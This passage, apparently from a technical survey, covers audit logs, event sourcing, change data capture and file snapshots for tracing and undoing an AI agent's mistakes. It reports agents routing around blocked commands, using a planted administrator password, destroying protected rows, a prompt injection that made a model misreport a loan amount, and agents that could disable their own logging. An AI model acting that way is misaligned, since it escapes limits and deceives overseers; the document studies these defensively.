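| Linked fingerprints and signatures | Work now | Work now, but signing a run's record is optional |
| External anchoring | Designed but not built | Optional outside timestamps for single runs work now; a program to anchor its ledger externally is planned |

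Arslan killed Janus's log writer 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no integrity violations. The verifier also checked a log of 100 million events in a little over four minutes, using only the log and a public key. But only Arslan has deployed Janus, and his experiment with a real language model used the cooperative path, where a client that ignored a refusal could still act. The MCP proxy also doesn't pass Janus's idempotency key to the tool, so a crash while an action is being released can make the action happen twice.

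NovaFabric usually seals the record when the run ends. The agent's programs can write to the record's folder while they run, and a seal can't reveal an ordinary edit made before sealing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore treats the folder as untrusted and has NovaFabric remove and report planted links and special files. Writing the entries to a separate machine as they occur would give stronger protection.

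An intact log can also contain statements that were false when they were recorded. In Arslan's loan experiment, instructions hidden in an application made the model report a request for 4,000 euros instead of 40,000, and Janus's checks used the lower figure. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an action alters the Executor so that it reports false results from then on. Detecting this requires comparing the log with the actual state of the systems it describes.

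## Rebuilding state from an event log

LogAct's Driver, Voters and Decider can recover from a crash because the log contains every change to their state. This design is event sourcing, in which a program keeps an ordered log of events as its primary record and computes its current state from that log. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) requires every change to the state to begin as an event. A program that edits its data directly and also writes a log doesn't meet this requirement, because an edit can bypass the log.

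The computation is a fold, which means that the program applies the same function to one event after another:

*state*ₙ = apply(*state*ₙ₋₁, *event*ₙ)

An event describes something that has already happened. Young's *CQRS Documents* contrasts the event "Added 2 socks" with the command "Add 2 socks". Adding socks to a shopping cart might also reserve them in a warehouse. A program that rebuilt the cart from commands might reserve the socks again, or reject the command because the rules had changed. Rebuilding from events avoids both problems because the program only applies changes it has already accepted.

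### Five events for one price

Suppose one of the products that the retailer's agent cut by mistake is a mug, and the employee later changes its price twice:

| Event | Who | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Listed at 10.00 | Staff | 10.00 |
| 2. Raised by 1.00 | Staff | 11.00 |
| 3. Cut by 10% | Agent | 9.90 |
| 4. Raised by 0.50 for new packaging | Employee | 10.40 |
| 5. Halved for clearance | Employee | 5.20 |

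Replaying all five events gives the current price, and stopping after event 2 gives the price just before the agent's mistake.

A view computed from the log is called a projection. The price list is one, and the retailer can add others later, such as a list of every price that session `s-4127` changed. Greg Young's chapter on correcting mistakes in event logs, *Whoops, I Did It Again* (Leanpub), recommends building a temporary projection to find what a mistake affected. The same projection can show the effects of a correction before anyone applies it to the live data.

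Snapshots shorten the replay. If the program has saved the price after event 4, it only needs to apply event 5. But that snapshot already includes the agent's price cut from event 3, so the program can't use it to compute the price without the cut. For that, Fowler (2005), in *Parallel Model*, advises starting from the last snapshot before the first event that will differ, which for the mug is event 3.

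Event logs usually outlive the code that wrote them. If early events give a price without a currency and the current program requires one, someone has to convert the old events or keep code that can read them. Changes to the apply function are harder to notice. A new rounding rule, applied to old events, can produce prices that the shop never charged. Fowler distinguishes bug fixes, which should change the results of old events, from rules that changed on a known date, such as a fee of $10 before 18 November and $15 afterwards. In the second case the program has to keep both rules.

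### Three ways to undo the agent's cut

**Replaying a shorter prefix**, with only events 1 and 2, gives 11.00. This removes the agent's cut, but it also removes the packaging charge and the clearance sale, so it has the same drawback as restoring an old snapshot.

Replaying the log without event 3 takes the price from 11.00 to 11.50 and then to 5.75. Targeted reversal aims for this result, but it depends on how the employee's changes were recorded. If event 5 had been "Price set to 5.20", the replay would end at 5.20 with or without the agent's cut.

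Errors are easier to correct when events store the inputs to a calculation as well as its result. In a hotel booking example by Dudycz, an event records a total of 1,526.00, including 98.00 in city tax calculated at the April rate for all seven nights. Five of the nights were in March, when the tax was lower, so the tax should have been 73.00. Because the event lists each part of the total separately, anyone can work out the correct total of 1,501.00.

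The retailer can **append a correcting event**, so the log keeps all five events and gains a sixth. This event should add 0.55 to the price, because the clearance sale also halved the effect of the agent's 1.10 cut. Adding the full 1.10 would raise the price to 6.30, which is too high. The retailer can find the right amount by replaying the log without event 3 on a private copy and comparing the result with the current price. The sixth event should also name event 3 as the one it corrects.

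In the Leanpub chapter's example, someone transfers $10,000 instead of $1,000. A partial reversal moves $9,000 back, while a full reversal moves all $10,000 back and then records a new transfer of $1,000. Accountants generally prefer the full reversal because it shows later readers what the transfer should have been.

#### When later events depend on the one left out

Suppose the shop has an "under 10.00" page that accepts only products below that price, and the employee adds the mug to it right after the agent's price cut. In a replay without the cut, the mug costs 11.00 and doesn't qualify. The replay program can stop, skip the addition or add the mug despite the rule. The log doesn't record which the retailer would want, so the program should stop and ask.

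The dependency can also involve a different object. Fowler warns that if a replay leaves out the shipment of one order, the program may wrongly calculate that a truck has room and assign another order to it. Such connections are harder to spot in more complex systems.

In other cases, a later event is still allowed but is no longer true. The Leanpub chapter gives an example from share trading. A trader buys 100 shares at $88.90 and another 100 at $88.95, then sells 100 at $88.98. If the shares bought last count as sold first, the profit is $3. The purchase at $88.95 then turns out to be invalid. The shares sold must have been the ones bought at $88.90, so the profit was $8, and the "$3 profit" event is wrong.

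The chapter's solution combines two of the methods above. The system goes back to the last point when the trader owned no shares, replays the trades from there without the invalid one, and appends the new results to the log. The log keeps the old figures and the reason for the change, and any report that reads the log automatically gets the corrected profit.

This is usually the best approach for data that several people share. Replacing the old results would be simpler, but Verraes (2019) points out in *Eventsourcing Patterns* that a recomputed history can contain "facts" that never happened, while the side effects of the original mistake really did happen. If the retailer recomputed its history with only the 12 correct price cuts, the new version wouldn't explain why a supplier had received an email listing 40. Verraes recommends recording the system's decisions as events too, whether or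 not they were correct.

### What agent systems can rebuild

Event sourcing suits an agent's own state well because the harness controls every change to it. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg et al., 2026) describes a toolkit for programming agents that saves each message, tool call and result as a separate event. After a crash, the toolkit loads a small file of settings and status information, replays the events to rebuild the conversation, and looks for tool calls without a result.

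The team timed writing and recovery using 39,870 events from 433 programming tasks. Writing an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds and recovery took 7.4, whereas a call to a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. For the longest conversation, with 358 events, recovery took 32.1 milliseconds according to the paper's table, though its text gives a figure below 20. Either would be negligible. But recovery in this test restores only the conversation. If a shell command deleted a folder before the crash, the rebuilt conversation will include the command, but the folder will still be missing.

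*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which also rebuilds the agent's working data, a graph of items such as companies, claims and supporting evidence. Because a model's output varies, ActiveGraph saves each response under a fingerprint of the full request and reuses it when a replay reaches the same request. It does the same for tool calls. This also makes alternatives cheap to try, because someone who changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run pays for new model calls only from that step on.

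In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researched three companies and produced 671 events, including those from 103 model calls. Two runs gave identical logs, but both used responses recorded in advance. The match therefore shows that the code around the model is deterministic, and gives little evidence of how well replay works with live services.

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), by contrast, mainly rebuilds a list of tasks. Agents propose changes to files, and a conventional program checks the proposals, writes the files and logs the events. A verification command then replays the log and compares a fingerprint of the resulting task list with a stored fingerprint. This verification passed in both case studies, a web page project with 49 events and a clinical dashboard with 86.

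The fingerprint covers the tasks and some project information but not the source code, so the check would still pass if someone changed the code. The dashboard's log also has no events for writing files. Dos Santos Filho argues that writes can be inferred from the events that mark a task as claimed and completed. Those events may be enough to infer that a write took place, but not what the file contained. The log doesn't fully account for the task list either, since it has 30 completion events and the paper reports 31 finished tasks.

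*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a harness from Amazon, comes closest to restoring both the conversation and the files, using a different mechanism for each. It rebuilds the conversation as a fold over the log. To rewind an agent, L3M appends a marker to the log, and the model then receives only the messages from before the chosen point. To fork an agent, it starts a new one from a prefix of the old agent's log. Neither operation deletes history.

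L3M restores files from a separate undo journal and could not recover them from the event log alone. Before a file tool writes to a file, L3M saves the old contents in Git's storage, and a rewind restores them from there. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a saved file reads back unchanged, assuming that Git returns what it stored. However, Git's cleanup eventually deletes the saved copies. Rewinding also can't undo a push to another server, a web request or a shell command that has already run.

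### Replay and the outside world

Replay restores only the state that the program derives from the log. If the retailer's harness used event sourcing, a replay could rebuild the agent's conversation up to any step, but it would not change the CSV files, the bucket policy or the suppliers' inboxes.

If the retailer had also built its product database on an event log, it could compute prices by replaying the log. This works only if everyone records their changes in the log. If the employee had edited the price table directly, the next rebuild would erase her change without warning, because no event would describe it.

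Replaying events, like replaying commands, can repeat outside actions such as sending emails. Fowler proposes sending all outside communication through a gateway, a component that tracks whether a replay is in progress. During a replay, the gateway blocks outgoing changes. It also answers queries with saved responses, as in a command replay.

Some calls need both measures. Submitting an order to a delivery company changes the company's records and returns a delivery date, so the gateway has to return the original date without placing a second order.

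A replay that leaves out an event may need a response that no one recorded. Without the agent's price cut, for example, a later step might query a supplier's server about a different product. For hypothetical cases, Fowler suggests programming the gateway with plausible responses. That is reasonable for exploring what might have happened, but a repair shouldn't write invented data into live systems. ActiveGraph's default mode makes a fresh call when a request doesn't match a saved one, which could change an outside service if the call does more than read. Its strict mode reruns the agent's steps and reports an error at the first event that differs from the log. For a repair, the safest rule is to have the gateway return only recorded responses and stop the replay if none matches.

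A gateway can also delay messages. Fowler gives the example of notifications that aren't due until the end of the month, which the system can recompute until then. If the retailer's harness had held the agent's emails for an hour, someone who noticed the mistake within that hour could have deleted them.

### Event sourcing or an added log

Fowler (2006), in *Focusing on Events*, considered it awkward to express every update as an event, but saw connections to outside systems as the real difficulty. He also expected converting an existing system to be very messy, and said he hadn't come across one that had been converted. Corrections also take more work than in an ordinary database, where an administrator can fix 900 customer records with one command. An event-sourced system needs correcting events that every program reading the log can interpret. The Leanpub chapter argues in response that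 the quick fix is less simple than it looks, because someone may later need to know who made it, why, and which customers it affected.

An ordinary database with a log added to it can answer those questions too, as long as the log stores old values and the session that changed them. But it can't recompute the current state with a particular event left out. That ability would help little with the retailer's 28 wrong prices, because most of them only need their old values restored. It would help more in a ledger or a trading system, where one wrong entry can affect hundreds of later results. Fowler had mostly seen the pattern in accounting, and often in only one part of a larger system.

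It makes sense to use event sourcing for a new agent harness and leave the retailer's product database as it is. The harness has little state and already produces messages and tool calls in order, and the OpenHands measurements show that saving them adds almost no overhead. arc42's *event sourcing*, a reference page on the pattern, notes that a plain audit log takes less work when nobody needs to derive state from the history. It also mentions change data capture, which turns an existing database's changes into a stream of row-level events but doesn't record the intention behind them.

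## Recording and reversing database changes row by row

Change data capture (CDC) lets the retailer record every price change without rewriting its product database or the programs that use it. It usually reads the log the database already keeps for crash recovery and produces one event for each changed row.

### From an UPDATE to an event

Suppose the retailer uses PostgreSQL, an open-source database, and the agent cuts the price of product 17:

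```sql
UPDATE products SET price = round(price * 0.9, 2) WHERE id = 17;
```

The change becomes an event in three steps:

1. PostgreSQL writes the new version of the row to its write-ahead log, followed by a commit record when the transaction ends.
2. A decoder translates the log back into row changes. In an example by Paquier, a PostgreSQL developer, the output gives the transaction's number, the table, the kind of change, the old key and the new row.
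3. A connector turns each change into an event and publishes it. One such connector is Debezium, which by default uses a separate stream for each table, according to Red Hat's *Debezium connector for PostgreSQL*.

If the agent rolls the transaction back, no event appears. Otherwise the event contains roughly these fields, which Conduktor, a vendor of streaming tools, lists in a reference page:

| Field | Value for product 17 | Meaning |
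|---|---|---|
| `before` | price 9.95, or empty | The row before the change |
| `after` | price 8.96 | The row after the change |
| `source.table` | `products` | The table, listed with its database and schema |
| `source.txId` | 8812 | The transaction's number |
| `source.lsn` | 24023128 | The position in the database's log |
| `op` | `u` | The kind of change |
| `ts_ms` | 14:05:12, as a number | When the connector handled the change |

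Tencent Cloud lists the other codes for `op`: `c` for a new row, `d` for a deleted row, `r` for a row read during the initial snapshot, `t` for emptying a table and `m` for a message.

Even if a single statement had cut all 40 prices, the stream would contain 40 events with the same transaction number, so the retailer wouldn't have to work out which rows the statement matched.

### When the event contains the old price

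The `before` field is often empty. CDC formats grew out of replication, where a second database only needs to know which row to change and what to change it to. A repair also needs the old values, and each database has its own rules for keeping them:

| Database and setting | Old values after an update | Old values after a delete |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, `DEFAULT` | The primary key, and only if it changed | The primary key |
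| PostgreSQL, `USING INDEX` | The columns of a chosen index, and only if one changed | The columns of that index |
| PostgreSQL, `FULL` | The whole row | The whole row |
| PostgreSQL, `NOTHING` | None | None |
| MySQL, `full` (default) | The whole row | The whole row |
| MySQL, `noblob` | The row without long text or binary columns, unless they identify it | The same |
| MySQL, `minimal` | Only the columns that identify the row | The same |
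| Turso, `before` or `full` | The whole row | The whole row |
| Turso, `id` or `after` | Only the key | Only the key |
| Aurora DSQL | None | The primary key |

In PostgreSQL, the setting is called the replica identity, and the owner sets it for each table. Under the default, the event for product 17 has an empty `before` field because the update changed the price, not the key. *Clarify presence of old values when not using REPLICA IDENTITY FULL*, an entry in Debezium's issue tracker, explains that the project's documentation was misleading on this point. In sample events from Artie, a data-streaming company, `before` is also null under the default after a name change, but contains the old row under `FULL`.

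The retailer must choose `FULL` before the agent starts, because the setting can't add values to existing log entries. According to PostgreSQL's manual, the setting has no effect unless logical replication, which sends row changes to other systems, is in use. Version 19 no longer requires a server restart to enable logical replication if the log is at its `replica` level, according to the release notes (PostgreSQL, 2026).

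Under the default replica identity setting, PostgreSQL treats a table without a primary key as if it were set to `NOTHING`. Illuminated Computing's *Postgres REPLICA IDENTITY* (2024) tested a `NOTHING` table in a publication, PostgreSQL's list of tables to replicate. Inserting a row worked, but updating it caused an error. Turning on CDC for a table without a primary key could therefore break existing programs that update its rows.

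MySQL's default settings are better suited to reversing changes. According to the version 9.7 manual, the binary log is normally on and `binlog_row_image`, which controls how much of each row is logged, defaults to `full`. The `minimal` setting saves space, but Percona's *MySQL binlog_row_image set to MINIMAL* warns that it leaves out data needed to recover from human mistakes. `binlog_row_image` has no effect if MySQL logs statements instead of rows. Changing `binlog_row_image` for one session takes a special privilege, which the agent's account shouldn't have. The log also omits column names by default, so a repair program needs the table's definition from the time of the change.

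Turso's *Change Data Capture* describes a SQLite-compatible database that records changes in an ordinary table. The `before` mode stores enough to restore an old price, but checking for later edits requires `full` mode.

Aurora DSQL, an Amazon database compatible with PostgreSQL, offers the least information for reversing changes. AWS's *Understanding CDC records* says that its change stream, still a preview feature, carries the full row after each change but not the row as it was before an update. The stream also currently marks both inserts and updates with `c`. A repair program that treated every `c` as an insert would try to reverse the agent's mistaken updates by deleting 28 products from the shop.

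The old price may still be in an earlier event. If the last event for product 17 before the agent's session gave a price of 9.95, the agent replaced that price. This method requires an archive with no gaps. AWS also advises sorting the events for each key by commit time because they can arrive out of order. A row that didn't change between the start of capture and the agent's session has no earlier event. Debezium avoids this problem by taking a snapshot of all the tables when it first connects.

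### Logs, triggers and temporal tables

Three common ways to capture changes are reading the log, using triggers, and using system-versioned tables. A trigger is a function that the database runs whenever a certain kind of change happens, and it can copy the old and new row into an audit table within the same transaction. In a system-versioned or temporal table, available in SQL Server and MariaDB, the database keeps every old version of a row with the times between which it was valid. Someone can then look up, for example, the price of product 17 at 14:00.

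All three work below the application, which matters because writes can bypass the application's own audit code. *IronTrail* describes how this happened at Trusted, a healthcare staffing company that uses the web framework Ruby on Rails. The company's earlier audit tool ran whenever a program saved a record in the usual way, but Rails has faster methods that skip this step. Database migrations, manual fixes and programs written in other languages also bypassed the tool. An agent's tool can also bypass application audit code by sending its own SQL. IronTrail, the company's replacement, attaches a trigger to each table, so it records changes from all these sources.

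| Method | What it records | Main cost | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | Every committed row change, with old values if the settings keep them | Extra programs to run and monitor; a larger log | Database administrators; in PostgreSQL, a table's owner can also remove the old values |
| Triggers | Inserts, updates and deletes in tables that have the trigger | An extra write for each change; storage | The table's owner |
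| Temporal tables | Every old version of rows in tables set up this way, but usually not who changed them | Storage for the history | Anyone allowed to alter the table |

In PostgreSQL, the owner of a table can disable its triggers and change its replica identity, so the agent should never connect as the owner. This is easy to get wrong because an application owns the tables it creates. In Turso, each connection sets whether its changes are recorded, so an agent that can run SQL can turn off its own recording with one command.

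Trusted found that IronTrail's triggers took less computing power than expected but a lot of storage. After more than a year, IronTrail tracked 94 tables and had stored about 30 million changes, with one to seven million more each week. The company says no change has gone unaudited since IronTrail shipped, but the design can miss some. IronTrail ignores 262 tables, and its trigger doesn't run when someone empties a table with `TRUNCATE`. If the trigger can't write to the audit table, it saves the failed entry in an error table and lets the change go ahead.

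For a retailer with one PostgreSQL database and no streaming system, triggers are probably the best choice. They store the old row regardless of the table's replica identity setting, and nobody has to keep a connector running.

### Finding the agent's changes on a shared account

Neither Debezium's events nor AWS's have a field for the account or program that made a change, and a shared account's name wouldn't identify the agent anyway. There are several ways to add the missing information.

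**A separate database role for each agent** is the simplest way to track which agent made a change. A trigger can record the role that made each change, and the role's permissions limit the damage the agent can do. But a role doesn't identify a session, so if the pricing agent ran twice that day, its two runs would look the same.

With **a session variable**, the harness sets a value such as `s-4127` on its database connection, and the trigger copies it into each audit entry. Trusted describes this as fragile because programs often share a pool of connections, so the variable and the write can end up on different ones. In PostgreSQL, a variable set with `SET LOCAL` disappears when the transaction ends, so a write that misses it is recorded without a label. A plain `SET` is worse because the value can stay on the connection and label the next program's changes as the agent's.

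IronTrail records who made a change in a comment at the start of each SQL statement, where the trigger reads it, so the comment can't become separated from the write. But only the Rails application adds these comments, so a Python script that connects directly would leave a record of the change but not of who made it. An agent that writes its own SQL could also include a false comment.

**Transaction numbers** connect the harness's log to the event stream. The harness reads the current transaction's number from the database and stores it with the tool call. Every event from that transaction includes the same number.

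**A marker message** does the same job inside the database's log:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT pg_logical_emit_message(true, 'agent', 's-4127');
UPDATE products SET price = round(price * 0.9, 2) WHERE id = 17;
COMMIT;
```

The function writes a message to the log without needing a table, so Debezium's *Add example of pg_logical_emit_message as replacement for heartbeat.action.query logical tables* suggests using it for heartbeats. The value `true` ties the message to the transaction. In the stream, the message and the price change have the same transaction number, so a reader can assign the change to session `s-4127`. According to Tencent Cloud's *PostgreSQL 数据订阅*, a guide to PostgreSQL data subscriptions, Debezium supports these messages only with PostgreSQL 14 or later and the `pgoutput` decoder.

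The harness should add the marker itself, because the agent could forget it or write a false one. The retailer should also give the agent its own database role and use triggers to record that role with each change. If one of the agent's scripts opens a separate connection, the changes it makes will have no marker, but the recorded role will still show that they came from the agent.

### Reversing the 28 wrong prices

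Each row event has a simple inverse:

- To reverse an insert, delete the row with that key.
- To reverse a delete, insert the saved row again with its original key.
- To reverse an update, set the changed columns back to their old values.

A repair program applies these inverses from the latest event to the earliest.

Session `s-4127` has 40 update events. Nothing in them separates the 12 price cuts that the retailer asked for from the 28 it didn't, so that information has to come from the original request. Suppose the retailer has loaded the events into a table called `price_changes` and the 12 intended products into one called `requested`. This statement lists the 28 errors:

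```sql
CREATE TABLE undo_s4127 AS
SELECT product_id, old_price, new_price
FROM price_changes
WHERE session = 's-4127'
  AND product_id NOT IN (SELECT id FROM requested);
```

The next one reverses them:

```sql
UPDATE products AS p
SET price = u.old_price
FROM undo_s4127 AS u
WHERE p.id = u.product_id
  AND p.price = u.new_price
RETURNING p.id;
```

The last condition skips the three products that the employee has repriced, so the statement returns 25 product numbers. Three products show the possible outcomes:

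| Product | Before the agent | After the agent | Now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, on the list of 12 | 20.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 | Stays at 18.00 |
| 17 | 9.95 | 8.96 | 8.96 | Returns to 9.95 |
| 31, the mug | 11.00 | 9.90 | 5.20 | Stays at 5.20 until a person decides |

The statement changes only the price. Writing back the whole old row would also overwrite a product description that an employee had improved in the meantime.

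A single statement is enough here because each product appears only once in the undo list. If the agent had cut product 17 twice, from 9.95 to 8.96 and then to 8.06, the last condition would match only the second cut, and the statement would restore 8.96 instead of 9.95. The program would then have to reverse the changes one at a time, starting with the latest. The repair also produces its own events, so someone can reverse it if it is wrong.

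### Where row-by-row reversal goes wrong

Price changes are easy to reverse because they don't affect other tables. Other changes can be harder to reverse because of a **foreign key**, a rule requiring, for example, that every line of an order belong to an existing order. If the agent deleted the lines and then the order, the repair has to recreate the order before the lines. Reversing the events from last to first does this automatically.

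Some foreign keys also delete dependent rows. If the agent deletes a supplier, the database may delete the supplier's 200 products too. PostgreSQL logs each of these deletions, but MySQL 8 left them out of its binary log because its storage engine carried them out internally. Foreign keys also complicate undoing an insert. If the agent created a product that a customer has since ordered, the database will either refuse to delete the product or delete the customer's order line with it.

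Triggers can cause a repair to reverse the same change twice. Suppose a trigger adds items back to stock when someone deletes an order line and subtracts them when someone creates one. The agent deletes a line for 3 mugs, so the stock rises from 10 to 13, and the log records both the deletion and the stock change. The repair first sets the stock back to 10, then inserts the line again. The trigger then subtracts 3, leaving a stock of 7 instead of 10.

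The repair program can avoid this by reversing only the deletion and letting the trigger correct the stock. Alternatively, a PostgreSQL administrator can turn off ordinary triggers for the repair session. But this also turns off foreign-key checks and any audit trigger, so the program has to check the rows and record its changes itself.

A sequence is a counter a database uses to number new rows. Deleting a row that the agent added doesn't return its number to the sequence, so a gap remains. The gap matters only where the numbers must be continuous, as invoice numbers must in some countries. PostgreSQL's change streams have so far left out changes to sequences, but version 19 adds logical replication of their values.

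Changes to a table's structure are harder to reverse than changes to its rows. After someone removes a column, later events in Aurora DSQL's stream omit it, and no event lists the values it held. Events from before a column was renamed still use the old name, so a repair program has to translate it. Turso records structural changes as changes to its table of definitions, which helps recreate a table but not necessarily its contents.

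The SQL Server prototype by Talius and colleagues offers a better way to recover a dropped table. The user opens a view of the database as it was at an estimated time before the loss and checks whether the table is there. If it isn't, the user tries an earlier time. These attempts are quick even in a large database, because each one reconstructs only the table definitions. Once the table appears, the user creates an empty copy of it and fills the copy from the view.

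`TRUNCATE` removes all rows from a table at once. According to Tencent Cloud, Debezium produces one event for each truncated table, and that event contains no row values. It shows that the agent emptied the table, but restoring the rows requires a backup or earlier events.

All of these methods work only if the log still exists. PostgreSQL deletes or reuses old log files once neither crash recovery nor a subscriber needs them. If the retailer installed a connector after the incident, it would start with a snapshot of the current, wrong prices.

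### An experiment with database mistakes

In the November 2026 preprint *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu tested what different databases can recover. They first wrote scripts for 22 typical mistakes, including dropping tables, deleting or changing rows in bulk and altering columns. They ran the scripts, with no language model involved, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite under five sets of permissions, with and without a backup, for a total of 792 combinations.

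Without a backup, only one of the 21 mistakes that the team could compare caused permanent loss on some databases but not others. In that case, the script started a transaction, dropped a table and rolled the transaction back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB commit the transaction automatically before dropping a table, so the rollback did nothing, and an agent that tries out a drop this way would lose the table permanently.

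No mistake caused permanent loss when there was a backup, but without one, permanent loss followed from 17 of the 21 mistakes on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of the 17 that applied to SQLite.

The figures without a backup probably understate how much data MySQL could recover. The team loaded the data with logging off and cleared the binary log before each test, so replaying the log forward couldn't rebuild anything. But if logging was on during the mistake, MySQL's default settings would have saved the old version of every row the script deleted or changed. Inverse statements could then have undone some of the losses counted as permanent. The team doesn't report trying this in the preprint.

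The figures with a backup are too optimistic for a working business. The team made each backup just after loading the data, and nobody made legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake, so restoring the backup erased no later work. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes also survived the restore.

In the second part, small language models carried out tasks with hidden dangers in 9,468 trials across nine database systems. With default settings, the models permanently destroyed protected rows in about 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite and 14% on PostgreSQL. They caused no permanent loss in 432 trials on Cassandra, which automatically takes a snapshot before anyone drops or empties a table. Across all nine systems, in more than half of the trials with losses (215 of 392), the models destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table.

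These rates are weak evidence about stronger models, since the largest model tested had 35 billion parameters and most had 12 billion or fewer. The team disclosed that it also develops a database tool. How each database lost or kept data depends less on the model.

When an agent had to free disk space but its permissions blocked `TRUNCATE` or `DROP`, it sometimes removed rows from the same table with `DELETE`. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Kaya and colleagues treat this as a weakness of permissions, because the rows are gone either way. But if the database logs old rows, the log keeps a copy of each row that `DELETE` removes, which it doesn't do for `TRUNCATE`, so blocking `TRUNCATE` still makes recovery easier.

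The agents' own reports were a poor substitute for a log. Of 739 trials with damage, 149 ended without a usable report, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before writing one.

The experiment also shows that the role recorded for a change does not always identify the agent that made it. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, an agent used an administrator's password that the team had planted in a table. An audit trigger would have recorded those changes under the administrator's name. To trace them to the agent, the harness's database tool would have to log the transaction number of every statement it sends, whichever account the agent uses.

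## Finding out what a shell command changed on disk

A database can log its own row changes, but ordinary files have no such log. For step (b) of the retailer's session, the harness has only the command `python3 reprice.py` and the reply "done". The script rewrote the price files `retail.csv` and `trade.csv` and deleted the folder `old-catalogues`.

### Why the command isn't enough

As with `cargo build`, the effects of a shell command often depend on things that the command doesn't mention:

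- `rm *.csv` deletes whichever CSV files are in the folder at that moment.
- `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` empties the folder named in the variable `OUT`. If nobody has set the variable, the shell reads the path as `/*`, and the command tries to delete everything on the machine.
- `npm install`, which installs a project's JavaScript libraries, can also run scripts that come with those libraries.
- `make package` carries out whatever steps the project's build file lists, and those steps can call further scripts.

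*NaSh* includes a short script that deletes every file in a folder except those open in Vim, a text editor. The script recognises open files by the hidden file that Vim keeps next to each one. Vim removes these hidden files when people close their editors, and after that nobody can work out from the script which files it deleted.

A reliable record therefore has to come from the files themselves.

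### Copies made by the edit tools

The simplest method is for the harness to save a copy of a file just before its own editing tool changes it, as OpenDev's operation log does. This adds very little overhead because the harness copies only the files it edits.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* mentions that `npm install` rewrites the project's list of exact library versions, a shell effect that this log misses. The log also has two weaknesses as a repair record. Undo starts with the latest operation and uses an in-memory list of only the last 50. OpenDev also writes each entry to disk, but if the write fails, the agent continues, whereas write-ahead logging would stop the change.

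According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. A rewind skips any file that is a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) or has a hard link (a second name for the same file).

Rewinding doesn't normally undo shell commands, but Anthropic's guide to the version for programmers describes an exception. If an edit tool has modified the same file in the main conversation, a saved copy exists, so the rewind can undo the shell command's change too. A rewind could therefore recover `retail.csv` only if the agent had also used the edit tool on it. In the retailer's session, the agent had used that tool only on `pricing.yaml`, so a rewind would restore that file and leave the script's damage in place.

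### Comparing the folder before and after

The harness can instead list every file with its fingerprint before the command and again afterwards. A path only in the first list is a deleted file, a path only in the second is a new file, and a path in both with different fingerprints is a file whose content changed. For the Python script, this comparison would find the two price files and everything that was in `old-catalogues`.

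The lists identify the files the script changed, but repairing them also requires copies of the old files. The comparison also misses any file that the script both created and deleted.

Fingerprinting files takes time mainly because every file has to be read. The disk that Zhong and colleagues used for their speed tests read about 0.5 GB per second when the data wasn't already in memory. At that speed, fingerprinting a 10 GB project takes 20 seconds. Comparing file sizes and modification times is much faster but less reliable. For example, changing a price in a CSV file from 9.95 to 8.96 doesn't change the file's size, so the comparison misses the edit if a program also resets the modification time.

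### Shadow Git repositories

Git can do this comparison and also keep the old files. OpenDev stores its snapshots in a shadow repository, a second Git repository that the harness keeps outside the project so that the snapshots don't appear in the project's own history. For each snapshot, Git stores the current contents of the project and returns one fingerprint for the whole folder. To undo a step, OpenDev compares the folder with the snapshot and restores the files that differ.

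*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects the snapshots more closely to the log. Its recorder takes a snapshot after every model call and tool call, and each log entry names the snapshots before and after it. The entry for `python3 reprice.py` would identify the two snapshots to compare.

The team tested whether agents could use these snapshots to recover from their mistakes. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it could only continue from the current state, 78.0% when it started over with notes from earlier attempts, and 87.8% when it could return to a snapshot of its choice. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2%, but the difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. Going back didn't erase anyone else's work in these tasks, but it could in the retailer's folder.

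A shadow repository also has some gaps:

- Git doesn't store empty folders, or any file permission except whether a file can run as a program. If `old-catalogues` contained an empty subfolder that a nightly job writes to, the restored folder would lack it, and the job might fail.
- AgentRewind's snapshots exclude the project's own Git history. If the main project folder is a Git repository, a rewind restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in place.
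- AgentRewind doesn't save caches and build folders, and it deletes them during a restore. If an employee had put a file there, it would be lost.

Undo features can also be coarser than the snapshots behind them. Kilo, a coding agent, takes snapshots around every model call but lets users go back only to the point before one of their own messages. The retailer gave a single instruction, so undoing the script this way would also undo the edit to `pricing.yaml`. Google's *Checkpointing* says that restoring a checkpoint in Gemini CLI, where the feature is off by default, reverts all the project's files. Using Git directly is better for targeted reversal because it can restore a single file from a snapshot.

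#### Ignored and very large files

Many projects have a `.gitignore` file, which lists files that Git should leave out, such as build output, passwords and bulky data. Shadow repositories usually follow the same list, so they often lack the same files that are missing from the project's own history. OpenDev copies the list to avoid storing build output.

Some products exclude more files from their checkpoints. Roo Code also leaves out images, archives, database files, logs and settings files with sensitive information. IBM's Bob excludes archives, databases and logs, along with files stored through Git LFS, a Git extension for large files. Cline, by contrast, says its checkpoints include files that the project's own repository doesn't track.

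A command can change files even when comparing snapshots shows no difference, because a shadow repository that follows `.gitignore` doesn't copy ignored files. If the retailer's `.gitignore` contains `*.csv`, the shadow repository will have no copy of either price file, and comparing the snapshots would show the deleted folder but not the changed prices.

The harness should check these files separately. Before the agent's first shell command, it can get a list of ignored files from Git, add any others that the shadow repository excludes, and record their fingerprints. It can then copy the small ones to a protected folder. For very large files, some file systems can make a copy that shares its data with the original until one of them changes, which takes almost no time or space at first. If the file system can't do this and a full copy would take too much time or space, the harness should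 log that the file has no backup, so that someone can decide whether the agent needs write access to it.

### Overlays and inverse overlays

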